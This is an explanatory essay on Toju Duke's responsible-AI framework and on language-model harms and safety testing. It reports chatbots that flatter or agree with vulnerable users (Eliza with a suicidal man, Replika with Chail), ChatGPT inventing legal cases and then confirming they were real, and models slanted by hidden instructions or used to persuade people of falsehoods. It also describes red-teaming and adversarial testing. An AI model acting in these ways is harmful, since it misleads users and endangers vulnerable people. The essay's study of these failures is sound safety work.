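# Toju Duke on AI safety and the harms of large language models

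## Who Toju Duke is and what she means by safety

Toju Duke is a London-based adviser, author and speaker on responsible AI, the practical side of AI ethics. It covers the processes developers use to reduce harm when they build and release AI systems. She spent ten years at Google, where her last role was programme manager for responsible AI at Google Research, and set out her approach in *Building Responsible AI Algorithms* (2023). Much of her work concerns large language models. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text until they can predict the next word well, which also enables them to write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models.

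Toju Duke uses "safety" to mean that a system's outputs should not hurt individual people, physically or mentally. She treats it as one of ten areas that a developer has to attend to. Many other researchers use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes that very capable systems might cause.

### From advertising to responsible AI

Duke came to the field from social science and marketing. Her profile on a speakers' directory, SpeakerHub's *Toju Duke*, lists a first degree in sociology and political science from Bayero University, a master's in design, marketing and communication from the University of Huddersfield, and a master's in artificial intelligence completed in 2023. In an August 2023 interview, Future Medicine's *Responsible AI an interview with Toju Duke*, she said she began as a secretary at a non-profit in Nigeria, became a digital media editor there, moved to the UK to study,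 and worked in marketing before Google hired her as a specialist on its advertising products. She rose to product lead for Google Travel in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Duke moved into responsible AI gradually. While still at Google Travel, she asked to join the company's responsible AI team. She spent a fifth of her working time with the team, then joined it full time on a six-month assignment, as she told Silicon Republic in about 2021. In the Future Medicine interview she gave the length of this work as two years at Google Research, but her SpeakerHub profile lists three years. The part-time start may explain the difference. Her programmes dealt mainly with large-scale models and the processes Google's product and research teams applied to them. Her list of publications includes three Google papers on language models, one of which is the paper on LaMDA, a conversational model.

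Before Duke left Google in 2023, she ran the UK chapter of the non-profit Women in AI and founded Diverse AI. Diverse AI runs education and research programmes for groups under-represented in the field, according to the Speakers Associates bureau profile *Toju Duke*. She also founded Bedrock AI, which advises organisations on governing and deploying AI. SpeakerHub lists the governments of Moldova and Kazakhstan among her clients. Later, on the podcast AI Made Simple, she discussed businesses that deploy AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) without safeguards.

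Duke writes as someone who ran checks on models, and she addresses her framework to teams with a product to release.

### The ten areas

Apress, her publisher, opens only the first lines of the book's chapters to non-subscribers, while her interviews and reports of her lectures are free to read. The fullest open statement of the framework is the one she gave to Future Medicine. Its ten areas, in her order, are these:

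1. Responsibility: people know their own part in building a system and the harm it could do, and the organisation examines failures without hunting for someone to blame.
2. AI principles: the organisation decides which applications it will work on and which it will avoid.
3. Data: teams check the accuracy and quality of their datasets and respect the law, copyright included.
4. Fairness: teams learn the different fairness metrics and test the model for bias across protected attributes, such as sex or race.
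5. Safety: teams look for outputs that could harm people physically or psychologically, and use what they find to build guardrails.
6. Human-in-the-loop: a diverse group of people labels data according to the organisation's policies, and human feedback guides the model's training.
7. Explainability: since nobody can readily trace how a model reaches a decision, teams at least document and register their models and datasets.
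8. Privacy: teams protect personal data, for instance with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal almost nothing about any one person.
9. Robustness: teams harden the model against malicious actors.
10. AI ethics: this takes in the energy that large models consume, and the low pay and psychological injuries of the workers who label toxic content.

The same ten headings are the chapters of Duke's book, *Building Responsible AI Algorithms*. She groups the first three as the foundation, the next six as implementation and the last as ethical considerations. Safety falls under implementation, so it is something a team works on for a particular model after settling its principles and data. The publisher's description says readers will learn to identify harms "per task", which implies that a model safe enough for one use may be unsafe in another.

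### Harm to body and mind

Duke (2023) begins *Safety*, the book's fifth chapter, by observing that nobody wants to be in danger, "whether it's physically, emotionally, or mentally". Harm, Duke writes, threatens a person's well-being and livelihood whatever the setting and whoever or whatever causes it. This account of safety starts with the person harmed rather than the machine, so a chatbot can work exactly as its developers intended and still be unsafe if its replies distress the people who read them.

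The Future Medicine interview has a shorter phrase, "physical and psychological safety". Here "psychological" covers what the chapter divides into emotional and mental, and is unrelated to the management term "psychological safety", which means that employees feel able to speak up at work. The shorter phrase leaves out livelihood, though lost income would fit more easily under fairness, where Duke puts credit decisions that disadvantage women.

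She put the idea as a question in another interview, European Business Magazine's *Championing Responsible AI*. The magazine posted it later, but her remarks date from 2023, since she places the launch of ChatGPT in the previous year. She asks whether a model's output is safe and whether it could "lead to further harm". The second question matters for language models because a chatbot can contribute to a physical injury only through what somebody does after reading its reply. Several of the cases Duke cites, including a suicide, are of this kind, so her notion of safety has to cover what readers do in response to the output.

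In the same interview, Duke describes freedom from harm, psychological, mental, physical "or otherwise", as a major principle of ethical AI in general. If all ten areas exist to prevent harm, then harm cannot be what distinguishes safety, the fifth, from the other nine. Safety most plausibly differs in protecting the people whom the finished model's outputs reach. Her treatment of data workers supports this reading. She says that most of them suffer from post-traumatic stress because of the toxic material they label, but she classes this psychological harm, which occurs while the model is being made, under AI ethics.

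Duke's entry on safety covers only physical and psychological harm, though she does not argue for that limit. *Risk of What*, a paper on the scope of safety engineering, argues for a similar limit. It proposes that safety assessments of AI should cover psychological as well as physical harm, partly because of the evidence from social media. It opposes adding systemic harms, meaning damage to social arrangements as a whole, because safety engineers would then have to guard against so many undesirable outcomes that their methods for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks would be inadequate. Duke worries about systemic harms too, and mentioned to Future Medicine both political division and the concentration of power, but she presents them as reasons for having a responsible AI framework at all rather than including them under safety.

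The definition lacks a threshold. A blunt but accurate answer about a medical condition may upset the person who asked, and neither the chapter's opening nor the interviews specify how severe or how likely the distress must be to make an output unsafe.

### Where safety meets fairness, robustness and privacy

Testing a model for fairness means comparing how it treats at least two groups of people. A lending model that gives women lower credit limits than men with the same finances is unfair even if no applicant is physically or psychologically harmed. A single dangerous reply to one user is enough to show that a model is unsafe, without any comparison between groups.

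In *Robustness*, Duke (2023) describes robustness as protection from cyberattacks and a measure of how stable an algorithm's performance is. A model can be robust in this sense and still be unsafe if it consistently gives harmful advice and no intruder can alter it. The word "adversarial" can cause confusion because Duke uses it for both safety and robustness. In the Future Medicine interview, she lists adversarial tests under safety, where they reveal unsafe outputs, and adversarial training under robustness, where it helps a model resist attempts to corrupt its data. The two areas overlap when an attacker tries to make a chatbot produce something harmful. If the attack succeeds, that is a failure of robustness, and the harmful reply is also a failure of safety.

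For Duke, privacy concerns the personal data that developers gather from the internet and train their models on. A breach is wrong even if no one suffers physically or mentally. It also becomes a safety matter if, for example, a chatbot gives a person's home address to someone who means them harm.

These areas can overlap, as in one of Duke's own examples. In a 2023 lecture at Birmingham Business School, she mentioned a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI can improve lives, but only if it's built responsibly*. The case concerns psychological safety, because members of those groups could be hurt by reading the remarks, and also unfairness, because the chatbot insulted some groups and not others.

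The two descriptions call for different measurements, and a model can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a chatbot produces an insult in 2 per cent of its replies about each group. A comparison between groups would show no difference, but the chatbot is plainly unsafe. Now suppose it insults only one minority, again in 2 per cent of replies, and one conversation in ten concerns that minority. The overall rate is then 0.2 per cent, which a team that looked only at that figure might accept, even though one minority receives all of the abuse. Fixing one problem can also worsen the other. A filter that blocked every reply mentioning the minority would stop the insults, but it would leave members of that minority with a chatbot that could not talk about them. Duke's framework covers the two in separate chapters, which at least gives a team a reason to run both tests.

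### Safety in the second book

In January 2025 Apress published a sequel, *Responsible AI in Practice*, which Duke wrote with Paolo Giudici, a statistician at the University of Pavia. It moves from building models to assessing and managing their risks. The subtitle is *A Practical Guide to Safe and Human AI*, but none of the ten chapters has safety as its heading. Duke and Giudici class "technical risks" as internal to an organisation and "ethical risks" as external. The technical category covers accuracy, robustness and security, and explainability. The ethical category covers fairness and human rights, privacy, sustainability, and human-centred AI. The remaining chapters deal with governance and a case study.

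The book is about "safe" AI but has no chapter on safety, most likely because Giudici was already using SAFE as an acronym. In *Statistics for a SAFE AI*, he expands it as sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability. Sustainability here means the resilience of a model's outputs under extreme events or cyberattacks, and has little to do with the climate. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also defines it as robustness. All four terms reappear among the principles of the book's central framework, SAFE-HAI ("Safe Human-centered AI"). Giudici's main tool, the Lorenz curve, reappears too. Economists draw it to show how unequally a population shares its income, and he adapts it to a model's predictions. The match is imperfect, since the book has separate chapters for robustness and sustainability and counts explainability as a technical matter, where Giudici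 had called it an ethical one.

If that is right, the meaning of "safety" changed between the two books. In 2023 it was one of ten areas, and a team could do well on the other nine and fail on it. In the second book "safe" seems to describe a whole system that is accurate, robust, fair and explainable. A model could have all those qualities and still be unsafe in Duke's earlier sense, because a language model that predicts human writing accurately will reproduce the abuse in that writing unless its developers prevent it. Psychological harm may well be covered in the chapters on human rights or human-centred AI, but it no longer has its own heading.

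Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) have since drawn a similar distinction in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. They separate harms, which are negative impacts that have already happened, from risks, which concern whether and how such impacts may occur. They list physical and psychological loss among the harms and assign the SAFE metrics to the risks. They argue that a developer can compute those metrics from internal data but needs outside evidence to learn how badly people have been hurt. For that evidence they use the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that held 1,498 incidents in June 2026 and rates the severity of each on ten dimensions, including physical, financial and environmental harm, differential treatment, malicious content and privacy. The ten dimensions do not include psychological harm, which is half of Duke's 2023 definition.

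## The harms she attributes to language models

In her interviews and lectures, Duke says that language models can produce abuse, state falsehoods with confidence, encourage people to hurt themselves or others, and shift their users' opinions. She usually describes each example in only a sentence, and the court records and news reports behind the examples are often more complicated.

According to the news site Verdict, Duke writes in her book that the fundamental problem is the openly available data on which developers train their models, because it is full of harmful messages. Verdict's article is mainly about bias. Her explanation accounts well for bias and abuse, but less well for false statements and hardly at all for a chatbot that goes along with a suicidal user.

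### Toxic output

At each point in its training text, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

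A model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and the formula treats an insult like any other word. If writers follow some phrase about a minority with an insult 3 times in 100, the best-scoring prediction gives the insult a probability of 3 per cent after that phrase. A chatbot that draws its words according to those probabilities will produce the insult about that often. The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* (2023) likewise concludes that a model trained on the racist, sexist and homophobic parts of the internet will probably repeat them. Chatbot makers have paid workers in Kenya to filter out some of the worst material.

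Duke illustrates offensive output with Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot that the company Scatter Lab gave the persona of a 20-year-old student. It told one user that it "really hates" lesbians, and it used a racial slur for Black people, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). The chatbot had attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month when Scatter Lab suspended it after a wave of complaints.

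Luda chose its replies from stored messages, whereas ChatGPT composes them word by word. South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained the system on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, a messaging app. The company then programmed it to pick each reply from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* explains. The insults were therefore most likely sentences that real people had typed to each other in private. This supports Duke's view that harmful material in the data leads to harmful output, but the data was not openly available. Scatter Lab had taken it from users of two of its other apps without their explicit consent, and the regulator fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for breaking privacy law.

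The system caused harm more directly in this case than in Duke's others, because a user only had to read the reply to be insulted. The complaints show that people objected, but not how much distress the remarks caused.

Duke's lecture also included an incident from December 2021, when Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a penny to a live plug. The girl had asked for a "challenge", and Alexa read out text it had found in a local news site's warning about the stunt, according to The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge*. The warning called the challenge "stupid" and told readers not to attempt it, but Alexa read only the description. Her.ie (2021) reports that the software seems to have chosen the page because it contained the word "challenge". The girl's mother was next to her and stepped in, so nobody was hurt.

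Alexa took this advice from a search result rather than generating it with a language model. The source was a safety warning, so not every case of harmful advice can be blamed on harmful source material. A developer who removed every page describing the stunt would have removed the warnings too.

### False statements made with confidence

Duke told Future Medicine that chatbots tend to produce incorrect information "with a high amount of confidence". Researchers call this hallucination. She gave the example of a lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing and submitted cases that did not exist.

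The client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. The judge, Castel (2023), describes in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* what Mata's lawyers did next. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's usual service, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He then asked for supporting cases, with prompts such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced them. When Schwartz later asked whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases.

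The invented judgments followed the form of real ones. *Varghese* named real judges and had a citation in the correct style, but its content was inconsistent. It began as Susan Varghese's claim over a death and became Anish Varghese's claim over an airline's refusal to let him board a flight from Bangkok. Another invented judgment cited itself as a precedent.

Next-word prediction can explain this combination. Citations follow a fixed pattern that appears in thousands of judgments, so a model is trained on many examples of it. The details of any one case may appear only a few times. The model can then produce a plausible name, volume and page number whether or not the case exists.

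Cleaner data would not fix this problem, because a model trained only on accurate judgments could still learn their pattern better than the individual cases and attach a real judge to an invented plaintiff. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, attributes the problem partly to training that aims at plausible text rather than true text. He adds that developers then train models further to give helpful and persuasive replies. That could make matters worse for someone in Schwartz's position, since a list of cases looks more helpful than an admission that there are none.

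ChatGPT invented the cases, but the lawyers submitted them to the court and stood by them. Duke describes the lawyer as unaware that chatbots do this, which is only part of what Castel found. Avianca's lawyers reported in mid-March 2023 that they could not find the cases. Before at least one of the two filings that relied on *Varghese*, Schwartz had searched for the case himself and failed to find it. He and his colleague Peter LoDuca did not begin to admit the truth until late May. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had been truthful early on. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), he imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable.

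The case shows that a chatbot can invent detailed sources and then confirm that they are real, but not how often this happens. It also fits awkwardly under Duke's definition of safety, because the losses Castel lists are mainly of time, money and reputation. False statements about named people come closer to her definition. The Markup reports that ChatGPT falsely said an Australian mayor had served a prison sentence for bribery, and named a law professor in a sexual misconduct scandal that it had made up. Accusations like these could badly distress the people accused.

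### Encouragement of self-harm and violence

Duke's gravest example is the death of a Belgian man in 2023. She told Future Medicine that he took his own life "based on the advice from a chatbot", which had encouraged him to do so in order to solve climate change.

The published accounts are based on reporting by one newspaper, *La Libre*, which interviewed his widow without naming her and read the conversations. He was in his thirties, had two young children, and had talked to a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks. Chai Research had built Eliza on GPT-J, an open-source language model that The Brussels Times attributes to the research group EleutherAI, so this is a true language-model case, unlike those of Luda and Alexa.

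"Advice" overstates what the newspaper found. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, it was the man who proposed to sacrifice himself if the chatbot, Eliza, would look after the planet and save humanity. The chatbot did not try to dissuade him. It followed his reasoning almost every time and seemed to push him deeper into his worries. It also wrote "We will live together, as one, in heaven", which The Markup treats as encouragement.

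He had been very anxious about the climate for about two years, and his wife was already worried about him before his intense conversations with the chatbot began. But she is convinced that he would still be alive without them, and the psychiatrist who treated him agrees. Their opinion deserves weight because they knew him, but nobody can test it. The evidence supports the claim that the chatbot contributed to his death, but doesn't establish whether he would have lived without it.

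In her Birmingham lecture, Duke also said that the chatbot Replika had encouraged a man to assassinate the Queen. The man, Jaswant Singh Chail, had a loaded crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. Replika is an app that lets users create an artificial companion and chat with it. Chail called his companion Sarai and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, according to Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023) of BBC News. He received a nine-year sentence.

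Chail's plan did not originate with Replika. He joined Replika on 2 December 2021, after buying the crossbow on 9 November. The judge found that he had conceived of killing the Queen earlier that year, before he became psychotic (*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, 2023). His main stated motive was revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919.

The chatbot did encourage Chail after that. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. Dr Brown, a psychiatrist who treated him, thought his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to such encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, disagreed with Brown about whether Chail was psychotic, but he too thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced Chail's intentions. Chail also told Brown that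 the hope of joining Sarai after death was quite a big motive.

Duke's summary leaves out how the episode ended. On 11 December the chatbot had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up, and Hilliard accepted that account. The chatbot had reinforced the plan and then helped to end it, which is better explained by its giving a warm reply to each message as it came than by its having learned from its data to favour assassination.

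Harmful training text does not explain that habit of agreement. "We will live together" is dangerous as a reply to a man who has talked of killing himself, but the same words are harmless in a love letter, so there would be no reason to remove them when filtering the training text one passage at a time.

Part of the explanation is that a language model predicts each reply from the preceding text, so after weeks of talk about despair and sacrifice, a reply in the same spirit becomes more probable. Commercial design may also contribute. In *Making AI Chatbots Safer*, from Issues in Science and Technology, an interviewee named Branch describes guardrails that break down when a user keeps returning to suicide, and blames designs that aim to keep people engaged. Each message about suicide also adds to the text that the model is continuing, which is a simpler explanation than Branch's suggestion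 that the model realises the user enjoys the subject.

Duke's two cases cannot show how common such harm is. Psychiatric Times (2025) published a review of harms from some 30 chatbots and mental-health apps, based on a search of academic databases and the press between November 2024 and July 2025. The review treated the reports as serious enough to call for government regulation, but described its evidence as "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored chatbot harms systematically. A collection of reported cases leaves out conversations that went well and harm that nobody reported, so it cannot show how often harm occurs.

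### Influence on what users think

People affected by the last kind of harm Duke describes may not notice it. She told Future Medicine that a study by Jakesch and others had proved that chatbots can influence how their users write and think. She called this effect "latent persuasion" and listed it as a recent form of bias. She worries that malicious actors could use it to spread misinformation and affect elections.

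The study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), tested a writing assistant, not a chatbot. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two saw suggested text from GPT-3, an OpenAI model, whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, and could accept it word by word. For one of these groups, the researchers set the model to argue that social media is good, and for the other, that it is bad. A separate panel of 500 people judged which opinions the posts expressed, and the writers answered a survey about their own views.

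The assistant's slant considerably affected both the posts and the survey answers. Jakesch and colleagues use "latent persuasion" to mean that a model can persuade people by making some views easier to express than others, much as a default option on a form affects what people choose. A model may favour one opinion without its developer intending it.

Training data could accidentally produce a slant of that kind, but in the experiment the researchers created it by adding a hidden instruction to each participant's text. When participants argued strongly for the opposite view, the model's suggestions began to follow their arguments, much as Eliza had followed the Belgian man's reasoning. The researchers therefore had to insert a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. A malicious actor could use hidden instructions in the same way to slant a model's output, even if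 its training data were unbiased.

Duke's word "proving" is fair for the claim that such influence is possible, but the experiment was not designed to measure its size in everyday use. The researchers gave the model a strong slant and chose a topic on which few people have firm views. The survey followed the writing task, so it could not show whether the change lasted.

There is strong evidence that chatbots can persuade people through open argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The AI was also more than three times as effective at raising real donations to charity,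 with an effect of about 21 percentage points compared with 6.6 for the canvassers. The people it talked to rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including giving information about what a donation would achieve.

Duke's concern depends on whether models can persuade people of falsehoods, since using accurate facts to persuade someone to give to charity is hardly a harm. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can do this, based on three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Someone who wanted to mislead voters could therefore have a chatbot argue for a falsehood directly, rather than rely on a slanted writing assistant.

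## Testing models for unsafe outputs

Duke wants developers to find harmful replies before users do. The description of her book indicates that they should first identify the harms possible in each task. In an interview with Future Medicine, she said teams should run safety benchmarks and adversarial tests, build guardrails from the unsafe outputs they find, and have a diverse group of people label data. She didn't explain how to carry out these methods. Google has published guides to similar methods and a detailed account of how it made its conversational model LaMDA safer.

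### From possible harms to guardrails

The harms to look for depend on what the model is for. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who tested AI systems for Microsoft, point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patients' medical records, and that the second use is much riskier. Once a team has listed the possible harms, it can write a policy on what its product must not output. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends tests that cover every point of such a policy.

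A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks Google lists for developers, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health and law, and measures whether a model answers truthfully. Developers can compare models because each one gets the same questions. But a good score on TruthfulQA is little evidence of how a chatbot would treat a suicidal user. Verdict reports that Duke advised companies to choose benchmarks that match the possible uses of their technology. She was talking about bias, but the advice applies equally to safety.

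In adversarial testing, people try to make a model produce something unsafe. Google suggests writing a few dozen prompts by hand for each kind of harm and then using software to generate more. Safety filters usually catch very toxic language, so the set should also include prompts that look innocent. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023) includes harmless questions that lead to harmful answers. The ten-year-old's request to Alexa for a "challenge" would be a good test of this kind.

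The failures show developers which guardrails they need, such as a filter, a list of blocked words or further training. A guardrail can also block too much, as a filter on every mention of a minority would. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) therefore mentions measuring both how often a model breaks a safety policy and how often it refuses a harmless request.

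Adversarial testing finds a model's failures but does not change the model. In adversarial training, which Duke puts under robustness, developers change the model by adding hostile or misleading inputs to the training data, together with the right responses, so that it copes better with similar inputs. A team that finds a failure and blocks it with a filter has done adversarial testing but not adversarial training.

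People have to judge the outputs both to score a test and to build many of the guardrails. Duke also suggests using their judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, which gives each reply a score *r*. It learns scores for which the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

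1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, while a reply that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The result depends heavily on what the annotators prefer. If they favour warm, agreeable replies, RLHF will strengthen the tendency to agree that made Eliza and Replika dangerous.

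### How Google tested LaMDA

Duke is one of many co-authors of *LaMDA* (2022). The team began by writing rules that the chatbot's replies should never break. Some rules prohibit content that could lead to harm, such as encouragement of self-harm, instructions for violence, and medical or financial advice. Others prohibit slurs and claims that one group of people is inferior to another. The rest cover harmful misinformation and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement, including support for a political party. This notion of safety is wider than Duke's, because she puts discrimination under fairness and a political opinion need not hurt anyone physically or mentally.

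People in the United States then held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. In some, they talked about whatever they liked; in others, they raised a topic they considered sensitive; and in the rest, they tried to provoke an unsafe reply in every exchange. The team warned them that the chatbot had no safety filters and let them stop if they were uncomfortable. Three other crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) checked each reply against the rules. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of the three found no violation.

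The team used these labels to train LaMDA to predict whether a reply was safe. The finished system generates several candidate replies to each message and estimates the probability that each one is safe. It discards any candidate below a set threshold and ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

The system removes any reply that the filter recognises as dangerous, however interesting, then ranks the rest and shows the user the top one. The team also trained LaMDA further on 800,000 good dialogue turns, which they used the model's predictions to select from 2.5 million in the original training data. This process relies on human feedback but is not RLHF, because it trains the model on labelled and selected examples rather than optimising it for a higher score.

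The team measured the effect on 1,458 turns from adversarial conversations that it had kept out of the training. The largest version of the model gave safe replies 88 per cent of the time before this further training, 94.6 per cent after training for quality and safety, and 95.2 per cent once it had also learned to look up facts. Unsafe replies therefore fell from about 175 to about 70.

Making the model bigger helped much less. Before the further training, a version about a seventieth of the size scored 84.8 per cent, 3.2 points below the largest. After that training, the small version scored 93.8 per cent and was safer than the largest model without it. The researchers had expected this, since a larger model still imitates the unsafe passages in its training text. Their result supports Duke's emphasis on training data, but it shows that developers can correct much of the problem without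 replacing that data. The labelled examples amounted to less than 0.001 per cent of the original training data.

The 95.2 per cent figure combines all the rules, so it doesn't show whether the remaining failures were swear words or encouragement of suicide. The conversations lasted only five to ten exchanges, whereas the Belgian man talked to Eliza for six weeks. *LaMDA* acknowledges that its labels miss delayed effects, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot, and leaves manipulation of users to future research. Most of the testers also found common problems rather than rare ones.

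In The Record's *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms*, Duke recalls working with the LaMDA team, which also wanted to run benchmarks on gender and professions before releasing the model. For these fairness tests, they checked, for example, whether the model called a nurse "he" or "her", and how often it mentioned women, men and non-binary people. Crowdworkers judging one reply at a time would probably miss this kind of bias, because there is nothing wrong with calling a particular nurse "her" and the pattern appears only across many replies. *LaMDA* similarly notes that the model might rarely refer to women as chief executives even if no single reply breaks a rule.

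*GLaM* (2021), another Google paper that Duke co-wrote, includes results from a benchmark of this type, WinoGender, which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people's occupations. The GLaM model was almost equally accurate for "he" (70.8 per cent) and "she" (72.5 per cent).

### Estimating how often a model fails

A clean test result can leave room for many failures. Suppose, as an illustration, that a team could draw 300 conversations at random from all those that users will have, and that it finds no unsafe reply in any of them. If the model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

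*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a million conversations would include 10,000 with an unsafe reply. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million tests without a failure. These figures hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

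Testers choose adversarial prompts because they expect the model to fail on them, so the prompts are not a random sample. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about suicide, and the model gives a dangerous reply in a fifth of those conversations and in no others. The overall failure rate is then 0.02 per cent. A random test of 300 conversations would miss the problem 94 per cent of the time. Twenty adversarial conversations about suicide would find it about 99 per cent of the time, but the team would see a failure rate of around 20 per cent, a thousand times the rate in ordinary use.

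LaMDA's final failure rate of 4.8 per cent likewise comes from provocative conversations, so it probably overstates how often ordinary users would have seen an unsafe reply. Singh and colleagues also warn against treating rates from such data as rates in normal use. Even a perfect score on adversarial tests would not guarantee that a model is safe, since the tests cover only the attacks that the testers thought of.

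### Benchmarks and red-teaming

In the Future Medicine interview, Duke uses the term "adversarial tests". Many developers call similar work red-teaming, a term from military exercises and computer security for playing the part of an attacker. Microsoft's red team also plays ordinary users who run into problems by accident. By October 2024, it had carried out more than 80 red-teaming operations on over 100 products.

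Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red-teaming is different from running a safety benchmark. A benchmark can measure only harms that have already been defined, while a red team can look for new ones. In one operation, the Microsoft team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could talk people into a scam. What a red team discovers can later become a benchmark, which lets developers compare many models easily. Duke's advice to use both therefore makes sense.

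Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a red team may struggle to interpret a harmful reply. Testers may not know how likely similar prompts are to produce the same result, or why the model responded as it did. They may also disagree about whether the reply is harmful at all. Repeating a test automatically can help them estimate how likely the result is, and Microsoft has built software for this. Detailed policies can reduce disagreement about harm.

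The Microsoft team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for testing conversations with distressed users. The guidelines are meant to give testers a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harms to the user ranked by severity. Guidelines like these could begin to provide the threshold that Duke's definition of safety lacks.

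The team also argues that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately draws it out, although most research focuses on attackers. Duke's cases support this view. Neither the Belgian man nor Chail needed to trick a chatbot into encouraging him, so tests made up only of hostile prompts could have missed the danger in both cases.

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants. Most practitioners thought red-teaming worked best shortly before release, after the routine checks. One said her team did it only for major releases, because doing it for every small change would be too expensive and slow. Early testing matters most when a developer publishes the model for others to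 download, because the developer cannot then withdraw the copies.

David, an algorithm auditor they interviewed, objected that testers trying to break a product don't use it as people do in daily life. He wanted another evaluation after release, including conversations with real users. The 300-conversation example also supports this, because before release there are no real conversations to sample randomly. Duke's procedure would be stronger if it explicitly included this later step, though she did recommend "ongoing analysis" when discussing AI in healthcare with Future Medicine.

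Testing before release can't remove every danger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. RLHF makes this harder but not impossible. They recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, which make attacks take more effort but never rule them out.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes creating and using benchmarks as the most common way of dealing with the risks of AI. Public benchmarks now cover harms such as hate speech, self-harm and bad medical advice. But no set of prompts can represent every use of a model. Developers also do not know everything in their training data, which may include a public benchmark's questions. If it does, a high score could partly reflect memorization.

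### The people who judge the outputs

The diversity of the annotators matters because people differ in what they recognise as harmful. Meier-Hellstern reports that Google's researchers found systematic disagreements about safety between raters from different backgrounds, and between raters and experts. Hiring a diverse group will not help much if a majority vote then hides the disagreement. Suppose that only one annotator in ten recognises a certain phrase as a slur. If three annotators chosen at random judge a reply containing it, and two must object for it to count as unsafe, the chance that they catch it is

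3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The reply would pass as safe about 97 per cent of the time. The LaMDA team used a two-out-of-three rule and did not examine patterns of disagreement, and it lists this as a limitation. Google researchers later released DICES, a dataset that takes account of such disagreement. A developer who keeps each annotator's answer can see when members of one group consistently object to a phrase, and can decide to block it even though most annotators saw no problem with it.

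This work can expose people to disturbing material, but Duke gave no source for her claim that most data labellers suffer from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Google compares labelling the outputs of adversarial tests to content moderation, because both involve looking at troubling text or images. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teams may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content, and that they need mental-health support and the freedom to stop.

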